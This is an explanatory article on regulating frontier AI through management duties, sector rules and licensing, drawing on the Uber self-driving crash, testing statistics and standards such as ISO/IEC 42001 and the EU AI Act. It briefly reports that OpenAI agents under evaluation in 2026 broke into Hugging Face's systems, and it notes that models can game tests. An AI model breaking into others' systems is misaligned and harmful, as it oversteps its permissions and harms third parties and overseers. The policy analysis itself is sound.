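# Management-system and sector-specific regulation of advanced AI

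## Ways to regulate a dangerous technology

Management-based regulation and sector-specific regulation are two ways to control the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Management-based regulation requires a company to plan, carry out and check its own risk control, without prescribing the technical means or the result. Sector-specific rules apply to one field, such as medicine or banking, and that field's regulator usually enforces them. The best-known alternative to both is licensing, which requires government permission to develop, release or operate something.

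The AI discussed here is general-purpose, meaning that a single model can write text and code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems did one job. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers make such a model by running a very large body of data through a neural network, a web of simple connected processing units. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake, and further training refines the model for particular tasks. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, though each law sets its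 own threshold for the term.

A deployer puts a model to use. For example, a hospital might draft patient letters with one, or a software firm might build a tax assistant on one. The European Union's AI Act reflects the division between developer and deployer in its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, which states that the model can go into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". Developer and deployer are often the same company, since frontier developers also sell chat assistants and use their own models in-house.

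The severe harms people fear most are AI helping with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and humans losing control of AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

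Expert opinion on loss of control shifted during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the incident combined the three conditions researchers had warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel defines loss of control more loosely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People halted the agents, so the incident was not a loss of control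 under the February definition, and the Panel does not predict a severe case.

### What a rule attaches to

A regulator can target a company, its product or how people use the product. For AI, the product is the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare these options with older fields of US law. Financial regulation mostly targets companies, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation starts with the individual drug, because what the maker does after the drug leaves the factory seldom makes it more dangerous.

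Two US bills that never became law illustrate rules on models and rules on uses. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic) and, after an amendment, at least $100 million worth of computing. Texas's HB 1709, which focused on uses, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a rule on companies uses a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development.

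All of these approaches leave gaps. The California threshold would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model of September 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding. Rules on use come too late to prevent flaws that arise in training, which users can hardly detect, and they can also cover a very wide range of activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under HB 1709 a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media. They prefer rules on companies, which can also address dangers that don't come from a model itself, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or sabotage by an employee. They concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the people who could do harm.

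What triggers a rule can differ from what the rule regulates. A law might start to apply when a company trains a single model using more than a set amount of computing power, and then govern security, internal checks and decision-making across the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this mixed design could be a sensible intermediate step.

Rules on AI also differ in how many fields they cover. A horizontal rule applies to AI in every field, whereas a sector-specific rule covers one. A rule on use can be either. A rule for AI in medical devices is sector-specific, but HB 1709, which also regulated uses, was horizontal because it would have given a bank, a school and an insurer the same duties. A sector's rules can also reduce the harm from AI without regulating AI at all. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulation should cover the entire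 chain of risk for a use and reinforce the structural constraints that limit harm, rather than focus on AI systems alone. For a biological attack, that chain would presumably include the suppliers of the materials.

### Five instruments, applied to a gas plant

Suppose a plant on the edge of a town stores chlorine, a toxic gas, in large tanks, and the government wants to prevent a release.

A **design rule** prescribes or forbids a particular technical means or action. Here it might require a certain type of valve on every tank and an inspection every six months. An inspector with a checklist can see whether the plant complies. But whoever writes the rule has to know beforehand where the danger lies, and a rule about valves does little to prevent a leak from a corroded pipe.

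A **performance rule** sets a required result and leaves the means to the company. Such a rule might limit the concentration of chlorine at a plant's fence and let the company meet that limit in whatever way is cheapest. But someone has to measure the result, which works poorly for disasters, because a plant may record no leak for twenty years and still be close to a very large one.

A **management duty**, the instrument of management-based regulation, requires the company to work out its own precautions. It must list the ways the gas could escape, judge how likely and how serious each one is, choose controls, write procedures, train its staff, and check from time to time whether all this works. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes management duties from design and performance rules by the stage they regulate. Design rules govern what a company does, performance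 rules govern its output, and management duties govern its planning. Some laws require a regulator to approve the plan. US meat processors need no advance approval for their food-safety plans, but the regulator can later find them in violation if a plan falls short.

A **licence** is permission that a company needs in order to operate. The plant may not store chlorine until an authority grants one, and the authority may be able to withdraw it later.

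**Liability after harm** makes the company pay if gas escapes and injures people, with no check beforehand. This gives the company a reason to buy good valves without being told to, but the reason is weak if its managers believe a release will never happen or if bankruptcy would cap the bill.

### The National Academies' grid

Regulators and scholars use dozens of overlapping labels for these instruments. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, tried to organize them in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries requested by the federal pipeline safety agency. Its chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts binding commands by whether they concern means (an action) or ends (a result), and by whether they are micro or macro. A micro rule addresses a single contributor to the problem, or a single path by which it could occur,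 while a macro rule directs the company's attention to the problem itself. The chlorine plant's rules fit into this grid as follows.

| | Means (an action) | Ends (a result) |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** (one contributor to the risk) | Design rule: fit this type of valve | Performance rule: keep chlorine at the fence below a limit |
| **Macro** (the risk as a whole) | Management duty: analyse how gas could escape and run a programme to prevent it | Liability and general duties: prevent releases, and pay if one happens |

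The National Academies treat licensing, or advance permission, as a strategy for securing compliance, alongside inspections and audits, and not as a type of rule. This makes sense because requiring a licence doesn't settle what a plant must do to get one. The plant might have to install a valve, meet a limit at its fence, write a safety programme, or do some mixture of these. Similarly, a decision to license AI developers would leave open what they must do to earn the licence.

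Management duties are in the "means" column, although regulators often call them "performance-based". Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who both worked on the study, explain why they consider that label wrong in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). A management duty is as prescriptive as a design rule in the sense that the company has to set up and run a management system, and cannot skip the planning even if its valves are good. It does not have to show that the risk of a major accident has fallen, which would be very hard to show for events so rare.

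The grid also helps identify what a regulator needs for each instrument. The regulator needs to know the right precaution for a design rule and needs a reliable measurement for a performance rule. A management duty requires officials who can judge a plan written for one company. It also requires companies to have people who can write such a plan, which can be a problem for small firms.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the grid to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They interpret the "guardrails" that politicians call for as micro rules. They prefer management duties, which they call "leashes", because they think AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed limits. They still see a place for performance rules where the task is narrow. For example, regulators can give an AI-assisted car brake the same test as any other brake.

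The grid leaves out how specific a rule is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") to exact instructions, such as a duty to test models by a set protocol. Exact instructions are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking. A management duty can sit almost anywhere on this spectrum, from one sentence requiring a company to manage its risks to a long list of documents it must keep.

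### How the choices combine

Regulators can decide separately what a rule applies to, how it controls firms, and how many industries it covers. US management rules for chemical and food safety, for example, differ in breadth. After a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators began to look for new ways to prevent chemical accidents. As Coglianese and Lazer recount, the federal workplace safety agency adopted a management rule in 1992 for firms that hold more than a set amount of certain hazardous chemicals. The rule applies across the whole economy, from drug makers to public wastewater plants. The quantity of a chemical triggers the rule, but the duty concerns how the firm runs its processes, a mix similar to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan describe for AI. Four years later, the Department of Agriculture imposed a similar planning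 duty on meat and poultry processors alone.

Licences are common within single sectors. A US nuclear power plant, for example, needs an operating licence for its particular site. But a government could also require a licence for every frontier model, whatever its field of use. One horizontal law can also combine several instruments. Coglianese and Crum point out that the EU's AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring by governments, and requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems.

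Regulators seldom rely on one instrument. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* found all four types of rule in use for pipelines and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Norway. Management duties in particular tend to come with micro rules aimed at specific sources of risk. Regulators are usually choosing which instrument to rely on most.

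Public argument about AI often conflates these choices. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026), a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to approval of models before release and proposes an "AI Safety Management System" centred on continuous assessment of how AI behaves in the real world. This would shift attention from the model's capabilities to its behaviour in use, and control from a decision before release to oversight afterwards. Neither change requires the other. A government could oblige a developer to manage its risks long before release, or it could license particular uses. Much of the proposal belongs in the "ends" column of the grid despite its name, since Stoica wants outcome-based rules under which conduct that is illegal for a human stays illegal when an AI system carries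 it out.

The following sections cover two combinations and compare them mainly with licensing of frontier models. The first is a management duty that applies to the frontier developer as a company, whatever fields its models are used in. The second is a set of sector-specific rules, under which each field's regulator controls the harm with its own instruments, perhaps a licence in medicine and a performance test for cars. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), by August 2026 three US states had already enacted laws on safety frameworks, the documents in which frontier developers state which severe risks they track and what they will do about them, and the federal government was regularly blocking the release of new models on criteria it had not specified.

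## The argument for regulating how companies manage AI risk

The case for management duties in AI builds on Coglianese and Lazer's 2003 argument that a regulator should require companies to plan for and manage their own risks when it doesn't know the right precaution and can't measure the result.

The argument starts from the regulator's costs. If research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing, any regulatory instrument would work, because officials could write design rules in unlimited detail or charge each firm exactly for the harm it caused. In practice, the choice depends on how cheaply officials can measure the harm, or a close proxy for it, and on how alike the firms are. Firms count as alike only if they operate in similar ways and their technology stays fairly stable.

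| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Design rule or performance rule | Performance rule |
| **Harm costly to measure** | Design rule | Management duty |

Meat processing belongs in the bottom right. US inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. The firms under the Department of Agriculture's rule also make products as different as ground beef and meat-topped pizza, so no single list of precautions suits them all.

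Even where these two conditions hold, a management duty can fail if companies plan badly or ignore their plans, and Coglianese and Lazer don't claim otherwise.

### The case for AI, in four premises

Coglianese and Crum place AI in the same corner of the table. They argue this for AI in general in *Leashes, not guardrails*, and for general-purpose models in particular in a companion chapter, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025). Their argument has four premises:

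1. AI systems and their uses vary and change too much for uniform design rules.
2. Regulators can't measure most of the important outcomes well enough to enforce performance rules.
3. Companies know more than regulators about their own systems and how these might fail.
4. A duty to plan makes companies use that knowledge to reduce risk.

They conclude that a management duty should be the main instrument, with narrower rules where a danger is well understood.

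The premises don't rule out disclosure rules or liability, so Coglianese and Crum deal with those separately. They think both are useful but insufficient. Disclosure helps only if people can understand what a company publishes, but developers' documents about their models are often too technical for ordinary customers. In a liability case, a court may struggle to decide whether to blame the developer, the supplier of the training data, the firm that adapted the model or the person who used it.

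### Variety among systems and uses

AI models differ in their structure, training and data, and a small change in any of these can alter what a model does. The same model can also do very different jobs. In an example from Coglianese and Crum, a restaurant uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, where a mistake matters little. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill someone. A regulator who had checked the ordering system would know very little about the risk of the new use.

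Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they are meant to prevent. Coglianese and Crum point out that if a rule bans using race as a variable in an AI system, the model can still learn to discriminate from correlated variables such as zip codes.

This premise is weaker for frontier developers than for AI as a whole. The workplace safety agency's chemical rule covered more than 25,000 facilities when Coglianese and Lazer wrote, whereas the United States has only a handful of frontier developers, so officials could study each one closely. But the technology changes quickly and its uses still vary widely, so a rule on how to train a model could soon be out of date.

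Some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, make sense for every developer, and a uniform rule for those looks feasible. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted rules of this kind. For example, they suggest that a law might require chatbots to give crisis hotline details to users who ask how to harm themselves.

### Measuring rare failures

A performance rule covers only problems that the regulator has named in advance. Coglianese and Crum add that companies may learn to score well on a test without doing much about the real problem. Rare failures also present a statistical obstacle, even if everyone is honest.

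Suppose a tester wants to show that a model's failure rate is below p. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than p, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To show that a model fails less than once in a thousand uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, or 4.7 million trials for the stricter target.

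Running three million trials may be feasible for a text model, though it would not be for a chemical plant, because a computer can send the prompts. A person or program still has to judge every answer. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, since a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

A bigger problem is that the trials have to be independent and drawn from the conditions the model will meet in use, and attackers don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. A test of three million random prompts would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. But an attacker who discovers such a prompt, or reads it online, can use it repeatedly.

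Changes to the model also violate the assumption. If the developer retrains it or connects it to new tools, its failure rate may differ from the one measured in earlier trials. Test prompts can also be too similar. If a tester produces 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 scenarios, the result may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, which would only show that the failure rate is below 3%.

So the premise holds for rare failures and deliberate misuse. It is much weaker for common failures in a narrow task, such as a medical tool that misreads a certain type of scan.

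The same statistics also constrain the companies. A developer that can't prove its safeguards work can't prove that its management system works either.

### What companies know

Developers hold the training records, the test results and the data on how people use their models. They also have an advantage in testing. Schuett and colleagues emphasize elicitation, which means drawing out a model's hidden abilities through careful prompting, extra tools or further training. The best techniques differ between models, and a developer's own staff usually know which ones work on theirs.

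Still, developers know less than this might suggest. Coglianese and Crum observe that AI firms are often surprised by what their models can do, and that users, not the firms, discovered some notable flaws. They use this to argue that regulators can't foresee every danger, but it is also a reason against relying on companies to foresee them. On some questions, such as how a terrorist group might obtain a pathogen, government specialists presumably know more than any AI company.

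The premise therefore supports having developers analyse their own models, but gives less support to letting them decide alone which dangers to look for.

### Why order a company to plan?

Companies already have some reasons to avoid accidents, so it isn't obvious why a law should make them plan. Coglianese and Lazer address this question with a simple model of a firm's decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs C. It learns M, its own gain or loss from carrying out the plan, only after planning. Without regulation, the firm plans if the expected gain E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M is positive.

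In their example, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing worth doing. The expected savings, E(M), are then $100,000. If planning costs $150,000, the firm won't plan, even though it might have found a change that benefits both itself and the public. A law can correct this by requiring only the planning, because the firm will carry out a profitable plan without being told to.

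Massachusetts took this approach to toxic chemicals. Its law requires heavy users to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

Coglianese and Lazer think that, more often, the planning and the precautions both cost the firm more than it gains, so the regulator has to enforce both. In food processing, for example, a careless firm may never pay for the harm it causes, because it is hard to trace an illness back to one plant. Severe AI risks are probably similar, since most of the harm from an AI-assisted biological attack would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. If so, a law that only makes developers write plans won't be enough.

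### The 2018 crash in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, reconstructed the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk, and the car approached at 45 miles per hour.

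The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking if it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

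The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

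Uber might have caught several of these problems if it had been under a duty to manage risk. It had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking during self-driving tests without fully replacing them. It had also cut the crew from two operators to one. Streetsblog California (2019) reports that this cut came five months before the crash and that the team had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. A duty to assess such changes would have required Uber to consider what protection remained after it had made both.

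Studying the route could also have helped. The road's median had a brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. Three months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in a day, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. Yet Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, according to NTSB findings reported by Fortune (2019). Uber later told the agency that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, so the company could have fixed the problem.

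Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of Uber's plan might have called for more testing at night. That might have helped, but darkness doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because street lights lit the road and the sensors detected Herzberg in time. The failures were in classification, braking design and supervision, and a reviewer who asked only for more night driving could have missed all of them.

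A management duty could also have failed here. Uber's engineers hadn't thought of jaywalkers, and they might have left them out of a written plan too. The stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years, so an analysis based on past accidents would have rated it as safe. A better written plan wouldn't have fixed the supervision either. Uber could already check camera recordings to see whether operators followed its procedures, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. Fixing that would have required a duty to follow the plan, backed by outside checks.

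Two simple design rules might have worked as well as a management duty, or better. A regulator could have required two operators in every test car, or told companies to leave the factory-fitted emergency braking on. Uber did both after the crash. The case for a management duty is that a regulator might not have thought of these rules before the crash, though neither required much knowledge of Uber's software.

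The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, and asked the federal road safety regulator to require and evaluate safety reports from companies that test self-driving cars. It also asked Arizona to make companies submit a plan for managing crash risk, and to have experts review the plan before the state granted a testing permit. Arizona's scheme would thus combine licensing with regulation of how companies manage risk.

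### Motive, knowledge and paperwork

Companies may lack an incentive to use what they know about their AI systems. Coglianese and Crum say firms are better placed than regulators to understand these systems, "assuming they have the right incentives". Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers lack those incentives, because competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety.

A badly designed law can give firms even less reason to plan. The firm with a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving expects to gain $100,000 from planning. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a precaution that helps only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected gain becomes a $100,000 loss, and the firm would rather not plan. An AI developer could likewise prefer not to run a test that might delay a profitable release. Even if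 the law requires the test, the developer can run it half-heartedly.

Coglianese and Lazer reply that regulators have to leave companies worse off for avoiding the work than for doing it. That requires penalties for poor planning, ignoring a plan and keeping false records, along with protection for whistleblowers and some independent measurement. Schuett and colleagues would give regulators investigative powers and perhaps station some officials permanently in developers' offices. These measures help only if officials can tell a thorough search from a superficial one. This looks like the weakest point in the argument when it is applied to AI, because most of the people with the skill to search a model for dangerous abilities work for the companies.

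Another objection is that nobody may know what good management of a new risk looks like. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that make other rules impractical also make it harder for the government to define good management. Schuett and colleagues answer that judging a company's safety practices is much easier than prescribing them. This is convincing for bad plans, because an examiner can see that a developer listed a danger and never tested for it. But deciding whether serious tests are sufficient may be nearly as hard as writing them.

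Where the criteria for a good plan are unclear, Coglianese and Lazer see advantages in regulators reviewing plans before companies put them into effect, since officials can then correct mistakes and offer advice. Canada required this advance review for fish processors, while the US Food and Drug Administration, which had fewer resources relative to the number of plants it oversaw, did not. There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator should be able to review their plans in advance.

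Plans can also become mere paperwork, as happened in the early years of the food safety rules. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year, and on about half of its visits the production line it had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector could only read records. The Department of Agriculture had staff at every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, nearly all because of an incomplete hazard analysis.

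Those figures show widespread non-compliance, but they don't show that the plans were useless. A later section covers whether food became safer. Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may "go through the motions" and conclude that a management duty needs regular audits. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to audit than the food agencies did, but it would need scarcer expertise and have to keep up with plans that change more often.

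### From broad principles to specific rules

A legislature that chooses a management duty still has to decide how detailed to make it. Massachusetts asks companies to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal chemical accident rule, by contrast, lists eight matters that operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and equipment inspection.

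Coglianese and Lazer warn against making a management duty too vague or too detailed. Inspectors may enforce a vague duty arbitrarily or interpret it to suit the companies, while a very detailed one takes away the flexibility that justified using a management duty. Some agencies keep the binding rule general and put the details in voluntary guidance, although companies may come to treat the guidance as compulsory.

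Schuett and colleagues propose deciding separately how detailed each requirement should be. The decision would depend on how well people understand the risk, whether a particular action would clearly reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. On this basis, they concluded in 2024 that a requirement to have a safety framework should stay broad, because experts disagreed about which safeguards were adequate for which dangerous abilities. They thought requirements for testing models should also stay broad, because the methods were new and changing fast. But they thought the government could already be specific about what developers must report, because the useful categories of information were fairly clear and companies had reasons to withhold some of it.

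They advise starting mostly with broad principles, supervising companies closely and building up the regulator's expertise, then moving towards specific rules as good practices emerge. Relying more on rules would make sense sooner if adequate safety measures already existed and officials could describe them, if people outside the frontier companies could develop safety measures equally well, or if legal certainty became a priority. For example, once developers and independent testers agree on a reliable test for a particular danger, a regulator could require that test and leave the rest of the duty broad.

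Schuett and colleagues note that a company that puts profit ahead of safety may interpret a principle too generously, but may also look for loopholes in an exact rule. This risk doesn't settle whether to use principles or rules, but it is why they want close supervision from the start. If a legislature adopts principles without paying for the staff to enforce them, developers will largely decide for themselves what the law requires.

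## What an AI risk management system contains

A management duty requires a company to run a management system, which consists of the policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews it uses to pursue an aim such as safety. Many of these systems follow plan-do-check-act, a cycle from industrial quality control in which the company plans its work, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

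### Plan, do, check, act

For a frontier developer, each step should end in a document or a decision that someone else can inspect later.

| Step | What the developer does | Document or decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | Sets the scope, decides how much risk to accept, looks for dangers, chooses thresholds and safeguards | Safety framework, risk register, action plan |
| **Do** | Trains and tests the model, puts safeguards in place | Test reports, decision to release, restrict or hold back |
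| **Check** | Monitors use, retests safeguards, audits its own work | Monitoring logs, incident reports, internal audit report |
| **Act** | Corrects faults and revises the plan | Correction orders, revised framework |

Suppose a developer expects its new model to be good at finding security flaws in software. It first writes down which models and uses its risk management system covers, including its own staff's use of the model before release. It then decides how much risk it will accept, lists the ways the model could do harm, and sets the test results that will trigger stronger safeguards. It publishes some of this as its safety framework and keeps the details in a risk register, a running list of every risk it has identified. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest that each entry in the register should record the person responsible,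 the level of risk before and after safeguards, the measurements that track it, and the next actions with their deadlines.

Developers would do most of this work before the final training run. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model, take a long time to build, and a team that starts late will be under pressure to cut corners to meet a release date. Developers can plan this early by using scaling laws to forecast roughly which thresholds a new model will cross. Scaling laws are observed relationships between the computing power used in training and a model's performance. Developers still have to test the model to check the forecast.

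During training, the developer tests the model repeatedly and has people search it for dangers that nobody listed in advance, a practice called open-ended red teaming. An AI model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, as Campos and colleagues point out, whereas an aircraft's safety risks start when it flies. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were under evaluation at the time, so checks that began only at release would have come too late. After the tests, senior managers decide whether to release the model, and they record their reasons.

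After release, staff search usage logs for misuse and test the safeguards again, since new tools and prompting techniques can make a model more capable without retraining. Internal auditors check whether staff followed the procedures. Management then orders corrections, such as tightening a filter or withdrawing the model, and revises the framework if incidents show that the original risk estimate was too low.

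### The main templates

A developer can base an AI risk management system on existing templates. The best-known ones differ in whom they cover and whether anyone can enforce them.

| Template | Covers | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Any organization that develops, provides or uses AI | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, controls, internal audit, management review | Voluntary, certifiable; published in 2023 |
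| **NIST AI Risk Management Framework** | Any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Four functions: govern, map, measure, manage | Voluntary, no certificate; published in 2023, with a 2024 supplement on generative AI |
| **EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 17** | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Continuous risk management inside a written quality-management system | Law, but the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
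| **EN 18286** | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Detailed requirements for the quality-management system | Published in July 2026, with legal effect from October 2026 |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for AI, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. An organization that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which checks that top management has adopted an AI policy and assigned roles, that staff assess risks and effects on people, and that the organization audits itself and corrects its failures. Risk management is only one part of the system. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) describes such standards as governing how an organization runs its processes overall to meet its quality objectives.

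The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework offers guidance but doesn't set a standard that organizations must meet to pass. "Govern" covers roles and culture, "map" covers the context and possible harms, "measure" covers testing and analysis, and "manage" covers the response. Mapping includes stating why the organization is building a system, who has a stake in it and in what setting it will operate. This is straightforward for a tool that reads X-rays but hard for a model that anyone can use for almost anything. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the existing ISO/IEC standards on AI risk have a similar limitation, since they mainly address narrow AI systems. They add that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models remain immature, and that most organizations don't list misuse scenarios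 systematically.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or critical infrastructure, to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Article 17 requires a written quality-management system with thirteen elements, including the Article 9 process, data management, incident reporting and a statement of who is accountable for what. A general-purpose model isn't automatically a high-risk system, so these two articles don't cover everything a frontier developer does. The Act has separate duties for the most capable models, which a later section describes.

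The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 turned Article 17 of the AI Act into controls that a company can carry out and audit. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, the standard was adopted on July 12, 2026, and took legal effect on October 14, when the European Commission published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a standard listed there are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the bodies that wrote the standard, describes it as the first to support the Act and mentions further standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

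The standard arrived before the obligations for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed those obligations. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). According to the amendment's text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), late standards, among other delays, made compliance more burdensome than expected.

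As this shows, a drawback of leaving the details to standards bodies is that a law may have to wait for them. Doing so also makes their procedures a public concern. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more openness about how these bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

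### Why a certificate for the system does not certify the model

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that an organization's management system meets the standard. It doesn't confirm that any particular model is safe, mainly because the organization chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer that accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe per year and one that accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year could both earn the certificate if they write down their criteria, test against them and correct their mistakes.

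An auditor looks at a sample of records on certain dates, and the developer may retrain its model the following week. The certificate then indicates that the company has a procedure for assessing the change, but nobody outside the company has seen the result.

US meat inspectors had the same problem when they could check only whether plants followed their plans. EU law partly addresses this problem by also setting requirements for the product. A provider whose quality management system fully complies with Article 17 must still show that its high-risk AI system is accurate, robust and open to human oversight. For frontier models, the equivalent would be an outside judgment on the model and its safeguards, which a later section covers.

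A certificate is still useful because a company that has one has at least named the people responsible and kept records, which makes a later investigation much easier.

### SaferAI's framework

None of these templates specifies how much risk a frontier developer may accept, or which test result should stop a release. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, try to fill that gap with a framework that uses methods from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Its four components are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

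Risk identification starts with risks already described in the research literature. A developer may drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must record why. Red teams from inside and outside the company then look for unknown risks. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long documents, which let a user supply knowledge about biological weapons in the prompt. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with such weapons only by using knowledge from its training. Finally, in risk modelling, the developer works out step by step how each danger could lead to real harm.

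Analysis and evaluation start with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe a scenario in words and limit only its probability. US aviation has long had a numerical limit of this kind. A failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

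Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration did for aircraft. In early 2025, they found no AI developer that had explicitly set one. Every developer that releases a model still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders can't tell what it is. Until a regulator chooses a figure, Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their own.

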